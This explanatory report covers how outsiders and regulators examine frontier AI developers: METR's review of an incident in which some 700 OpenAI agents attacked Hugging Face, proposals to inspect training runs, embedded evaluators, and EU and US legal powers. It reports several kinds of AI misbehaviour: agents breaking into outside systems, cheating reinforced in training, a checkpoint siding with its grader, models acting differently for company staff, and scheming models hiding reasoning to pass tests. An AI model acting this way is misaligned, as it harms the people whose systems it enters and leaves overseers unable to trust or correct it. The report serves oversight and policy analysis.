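After two days, the investigators would have had about a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually reviewed, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, would have chosen all of them. The investigators asked how OpenAI had selected the transcripts and pointed out the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI supplied the larger set.

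They then tested that set for completeness by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random from a separate record and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any inspector who receives an extract of a company's data can run a similar check by taking items from one record and looking for them in another.

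The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, and they couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too.

The three investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. A transcript of two million tokens has about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years, and many were longer than two million tokens. The agents used roughly $400,000 of free API credits, or about $300 per transcript.

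The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and the investigators expect others remain. Spot checks were difficult because a short excerpt made little sense without the surrounding text. GPT-5.6 Sol was used as a reader even though it was one of the models involved in the incident and had written more than 100 of the transcripts. Another developer's model might have missed different things. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines could have reread a sample without any transcript leaving the company.

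OpenAI had considerable influence over the public version of the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 to be published. The investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

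OpenAI arguably controlled the terms. It set the dates the review covered and supplied all the data. It also added one of the seven questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, and the answer could shift some of the blame away from the model. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, which matters most for whether it will happen again. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that OpenAI published its own account of this the same day. OpenAI had found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". METR's team did not check this account. Michael Chen, a science adviser to California's emergency services office,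 called for a "third-party deep dive" into it.

In their defence, the investigators say that a harsh process could discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. They say this concern influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, but that they stand by every substantive claim. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions readily and sharing more data than it had first planned to. Their defence of what they published is convincing, because the report documents something as damaging as an attack by about 700 of the company's agents. But it doesn't answer the complaint about what the agreement left out.

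### Examining a training run

Apollo Research had proposed a way to fill that gap seven weeks earlier. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a model developed during post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), as well as the finished product. The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want.

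A scheming model could pass every final test if it chose its moments well and nobody could follow its reasoning. But there may have been a period in training when it was clumsier or easier to read. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify looking. It proposes three tiers of access:

| Tier | What outsiders examine | What they might find | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
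| Checkpoint evaluations | Copies of the model saved during training | A bad tendency that appears and later drops out of sight | Evaluators need many raw chains of thought, which rivals could use for distillation |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning examples, training tasks, reward programs and the model's attempts at the tasks | Whether training rewarded the tendency | Evaluators learn secret methods, which they can't unlearn |
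| Process reviews | The developer's record of the problems it noticed and the changes it made | Whether the developer kept removing warning signs without fixing the cause | Nobody knows how much correction of this kind is acceptable |

In the simplest checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them. It's better if the evaluator can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on strange answers. Apollo has already tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. MINT Research reports that in one scenario involving breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

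In the hospital's case, checkpoints could save investigators a lot of searching. If one checkpoint recommended the developer's cloud company in 50% of the paired questions and the next did so in 54%, the investigators would start with the data used between those two checkpoints. Apollo suggests using narrow slices like this for first trials, or old training runs whose secrets matter less. A developer could also run the evaluator's grading instructions over its data and return only the scores, though the evaluator would probably need to see some raw data to write good instructions.

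Apollo distinguishes between secrets that are valuable in bulk, such as training data and chains of thought, and secrets that can be stated in a sentence, such as an algorithm. The developer can keep bulk data on its own machines and limit how much anyone takes out. But someone can memorize an algorithm, so the only real protection for it is a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and chip factories already handle comparable secrets this way.

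Process reviews would reveal less that rivals could use, and they cover why and how often a developer changed its training data, which the data alone don't show. A developer that sees alarming reasoning may be reasonable to respond once by training on examples with nicer reasoning. But doing so many times may produce a model that hides such thoughts, much as if the developer had penalized them directly, even though each training file would look harmless.

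Developers do some of this checking themselves. According to MINT Research, Anthropic has acknowledged that its own checks did not catch some faulty training tasks until after it had trained on them. Outsiders could work alongside the training run without having to delay a release. Apollo wants to do this work itself and would benefit from demand for it, but the August review shows that the gap exists.

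### The offer of a desk inside

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies host outside evaluators for longer periods. These "embedded" evaluators would have similar access to a company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

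Apollo Research welcomed the idea, arguing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the risk also comes from the company's procedures, for example if its monitors don't cover every agent.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, responded on September 18 with a list of conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum wanted evaluators to have:

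- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
- direct contact with the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation
- colleagues from other organizations, with different specialities and points of view, at each company.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories. Some of the forum's members stood to get the work, but the conditions would constrain compliant evaluators as well as companies.

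Critics doubted that evaluators could stay impartial if they had a badge and a desk at the company and were invited to Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares this worry but thinks auditors need access to people above all. Both points are sound, but they are in tension because investigators who talk to staff every day will come to like some of them. Rotating investigators and bringing in several organizations would help more than keeping investigators away from staff.

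Edwards also expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings doesn't settle this, because a company can leave a finding in and remove the evidence for it. Staffing may be harder still. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, since nobody can audit work they don't understand, and few organizations outside AI companies could supply such a team.

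Embedded evaluators may also get different answers if they appear to the model to be company employees. In Transluce's August study, models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator who works from a company account should therefore repeat some tests from an ordinary customer account.

### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic moved first, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

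That is a real change from the older terms, which still applied to a review METR published five days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped publication, but it made no redactions. METR has also published harsh conclusions about the company, including a finding in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). But a veto can distort the public record even if the company never edits a review, because readers see only the reviews it allowed.

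The first big result of the closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

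Inside access revealed that the private version of Anthropic's risk report was less definite than the public one about AI's effect on its research speed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

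However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions matter because the estimate is sensitive to method, and readers can't check METR's judgement, though it is worth a good deal. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. He adds that METR's access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models was restricted.

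OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
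| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, and many transcripts |
| Main limit on publication | Apollo can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its checkpoints and the model's attempts at tasks. This and Apollo's work on training come close to what Apollo proposed in July and what the August review had to leave out. The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says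 it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-level". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has a list of approved staff, and if anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for such reviews exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

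The rule about approved staff is the most damaging. The employee with the most to report may be one OpenAI would not think to approve, and few people will raise a concern if their employer has to hear it first. The rule on confirming what staff say is easier to defend. It prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, and Apollo can still follow up a remark by looking for documents and tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

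Transluce's terms include two useful safeguards. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, including results on internal models that the public won't see.

### Who pays the investigators

METR took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic for its reviews, and Transluce isn't taking any from OpenAI. MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from six of the companies. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

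It is hard for evaluators to operate without depending on the companies they evaluate. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Even without paying an evaluator, a company can influence it by being slower to share its next model.

AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the companies pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select". Someone else would choose the auditor, so a company couldn't pick a lenient one. Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors let their clients' money influence them. A common fund would also help with staffing, since nonprofits that rely on donations can't easily hire dozens of specialists. It wouldn't stop a company from restricting access. Preventing that takes a firm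 contract or a legal duty, such as the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

### Checking whether a published review was independent

Even under the strictest assurance levels, how much an audit can be trusted depends on the answers to the questions below. A bad answer shows which conclusions to discount, but it doesn't make the whole audit worthless. An audit report that doesn't give enough detail to answer these questions deserves less trust than one that discloses poor terms.

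| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The investigators, or both sides, with the exclusions listed | The company excluded the likely cause of the problem |
| Who selected the data? | The investigators searched for themselves or tested the extract for gaps | The company chose the files and didn't explain how |
| Was there time to follow up? | Return visits, with later findings that correct earlier ones | A few days and one batch of files |
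| What did the company refuse? | A list of declined requests and their effect on the conclusions | No mention of any requests |
| Whom could the investigators interview? | Anyone willing to talk, in private | Only staff whom the company had approved |
| Could the company stop the report or withdraw quietly? | No | A veto, or a right to leave without notice |
| What did the company remove? | Marked redactions, with a statement of which conclusions depend on them | A general assurance that nothing important is missing |
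| Who paid, and who supplied the computing? | No fee, or a common fund, with the value of any credits stated | Fees or future work that depend on the company's goodwill |
| What other ties are there? | Disclosed shareholdings and past jobs, and a waiting period before anyone moves to the company | No disclosure |
| Who read the evidence? | People, or AI whose work people checked on a random sample | The company's own AI, with few checks |
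| Who has the full version? | A board committee or regulator that can act on it | Only the managers whose work the review covers |

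## Using legal powers to obtain information

A developer can turn down a voluntary review, or accept one and hold back the most useful evidence. Refusing a regulator or withholding evidence from it is riskier. The European Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking a test, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. But a regulator can ask only about matters the law covers, and it often has to keep the answers secret.

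### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, three main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers have to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance, and it sets the deadline. An official who wanted to know when the hospital's chatbot changed would start with such a request. Because the answers depend on the developer's records and honesty, the Act also punishes incomplete ones.

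Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test the model only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to the journalist Isalia Stieffatre.

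The detailed rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), came into force on August 10, 2026. Access can include the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach. Together with the documents, this would give inspectors both white-box and outside-the-box access.

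The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. This uses the law to address the problem that Google and AVERI tried to solve with a secure enclave. The Commission would still have trouble checking that the logging was off, but a developer that lied about it would risk a fine.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it counts against some of the groups that know these systems best, such as Apollo Research and Transluce, which have agreements with OpenAI.

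Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement. The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for a missing training-data summary. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

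### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission's powers don't by themselves give independent researchers any access, but the Code of Practice provides for some. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access to three things after release: the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures, if one exists. Developers also promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission.

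Under the Code, formal evaluations should have whatever access suits the risk and the method, which can include activations, gradients and logits. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much to negotiation, so Charnock and colleagues proposed fixed access levels. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

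None of this would help the hospital much, because the Code's access rules concern dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A slight preference for one cloud company probably doesn't qualify.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission could ask AI companies for access but could not compel them to give it. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. On July 31, two days before its enforcement powers began, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent hacking incidents (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

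The first formal requests became public in September. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), but the Commission didn't name the recipients. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

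The Commission's requests for information concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organizations during testing. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

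So the Commission doesn't seem to have used its most far-reaching power, the right to examine a model, in these two cases. Seven weeks after the requests became known, the public knew what topics the questions covered but hadn't learned any of the answers.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry says that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having entered service. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both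 arguments, citing Euronews, and adds that the Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The virus comparison is a good reason to change the law but weak evidence of what the present law means. The Commission has two better arguments. First, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development, not just from its sale or use. Second, The Next Web reports that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI can't rely so easily on an exemption for unreleased models.

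Timing may cause another dispute, because the duties have applied since August 2025 but both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine on August 2, 2026.

Whether the exemption applies matters to inspectors because many faults first appear during training and testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the German think tank cep, thinks it does apply and leaves the AI Office no clear way to hear about such incidents. Küsters also points out that the most demanding tests, by definition, take place before release. Independent air accident investigators, by contrast, cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

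An unreleased model is harder to call "research" if a company's staff use it for everyday work, particularly if it helps to run a service that customers pay for.

### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These laws mainly require developers to publish and report information. They don't give officials a right comparable to the EU's to examine model weights.

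California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new or substantially modified model. The report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer doesn't have to involve any.

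Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies.

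SB 53 does cover developers' internal use of their models, which EU law may not. Large developers have to send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, by default every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's maximum for each violation. That is a small sum for a company that could owe the EU $1.5 billion.

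Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check that it follows its published framework. As with voluntary reviews, the usefulness of the Illinois audits will depend on the auditors' access to data and staff.

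### Federal demands for documents and testimony

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate any company for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

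Requesting marketing material is shrewd because the FTC can act without an AI-specific law if it can show that a company's claims to customers contradicted its internal documents. That could cover the hospital's problem if the developer had advertised its chatbot as neutral.

In October a White House task force also told AI companies to report security incidents and fix them. Its statement called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force later urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Limiting liability may bring in more reports, but it also removes some of the legal threat that makes companies answer questions truthfully.

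### A review whose rules are secret

The federal government also reviews models before release, under rules the public can't read. An executive order of June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these reviews. They finished in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

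Most of what outsiders know about the US government's framework for reviewing AI models comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers can submit a closed model for government review for up to 30 days before release. The government reportedly wants a nearly finished model, not early checkpoints, so reviewers would miss a fault that appeared during training but was no longer visible later. The company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. One source told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine which models it covers.

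The government justifies this secrecy on national security grounds. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests. The thresholds concern a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and publishing them could help a developer stay just below them or help an attacker identify which models are worth stealing. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who conducts it or what happens if a model does badly.

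On September 9 a coalition of 28 organizations from the left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to release the framework. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes a law. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could conflict with the Commission's right to demand access.

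"Voluntary" may also overstate how much choice companies have. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that an export-control order in June forced Anthropic to take two models offline. It cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that companies can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government asks of developers, or whether it treats them all alike.

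### One suspicion, four sets of powers

Suppose the hospital's adviser repeats the 10,000 paired questions every month. The chatbot recommends the developer's cloud company in 50% of answers in September and 58% in October. The increase is too large to be due to chance, and the developer's change log has no entry for the period. The adviser reports this to the authorities, who suspect an undisclosed change.

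| Power | What officials could demand | How soon | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Version records and an explanation, then both sets of weights and the hosting systems | Weeks or months for documents, longer for a test of the model | Perhaps nothing before a decision, which would leave out trade secrets |
| State laws | A report on the model, if the change is substantial; in Illinois, an audit from 2028 | At release for the report; 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) for a critical incident; up to a year for the audit | The safety framework and any model report, with redactions |
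| FTC | Internal documents and testimony about what the company told customers | By a deadline in the demand | Usually little, unless the FTC sues or settles |
| Federal review framework | Nothing that outsiders know of, since the review comes before release | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing |

The EU could find out what caused the change. Officials would first ask for a list of every change to the weights, system prompt and routing between the two tests. If the answer was unsatisfactory, they could compute digests of the September and October weights. If the digests matched, the weights hadn't changed, and the cause would be the prompt, the routing or the serving software. If they differed, officials could put the adviser's questions to both copies with the same prompt and check whether the preference differed between them. This works only if the developer kept the September copy.

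Even then, the Commission might find the cause but have no grounds for a fine. The Act requires developers to keep their technical documentation up to date, but a developer could record the change there without telling customers. The state laws are a poor fit because a biased recommendation about cloud storage isn't a catastrophic risk. The FTC has the best legal argument, provided the developer broke a promise.

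### Trade secrets

Developers can't withhold information from the Commission just because it is a trade secret, but they can limit who else sees it. They may have to mark each secret, justify the claim, supply a version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each removal. If they don't, the Commission can treat the material as non-confidential. It can also disclose material over the developer's objection, after giving notice.

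California lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than the terms of METR's review of four companies, which allowed some redactions to go undisclosed. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request. The state plans to publish anonymized summaries of them starting in 2027.

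### Protection for whistleblowers

Every power described so far requires officials to know what to ask for, and an employee can tell them that a file exists. People who work with AI developers can report violations securely through the AI Office's online tool, and the office promises to keep the reports confidential (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). An OpenAI employee could use the tool without being on the list of approved staff Apollo is allowed to talk to.

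Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It bars dismissal and other retaliation against employees, contractors and former workers who report them. But most leading developers are based in California, and an engineer fired in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to colleagues with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

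These protections don't cover the people who would know about the hospital's chatbot. A contractor who wrote slanted examples about cloud companies isn't a covered employee under SB 53, and the examples create no catastrophic risk. California's general labour law protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, so an engineer might be safe telling the FTC that the company had deceived its customers. But the engineer would first have to work out that a commercial bias could be illegal, probably without showing the files to a lawyer the company hadn't approved.
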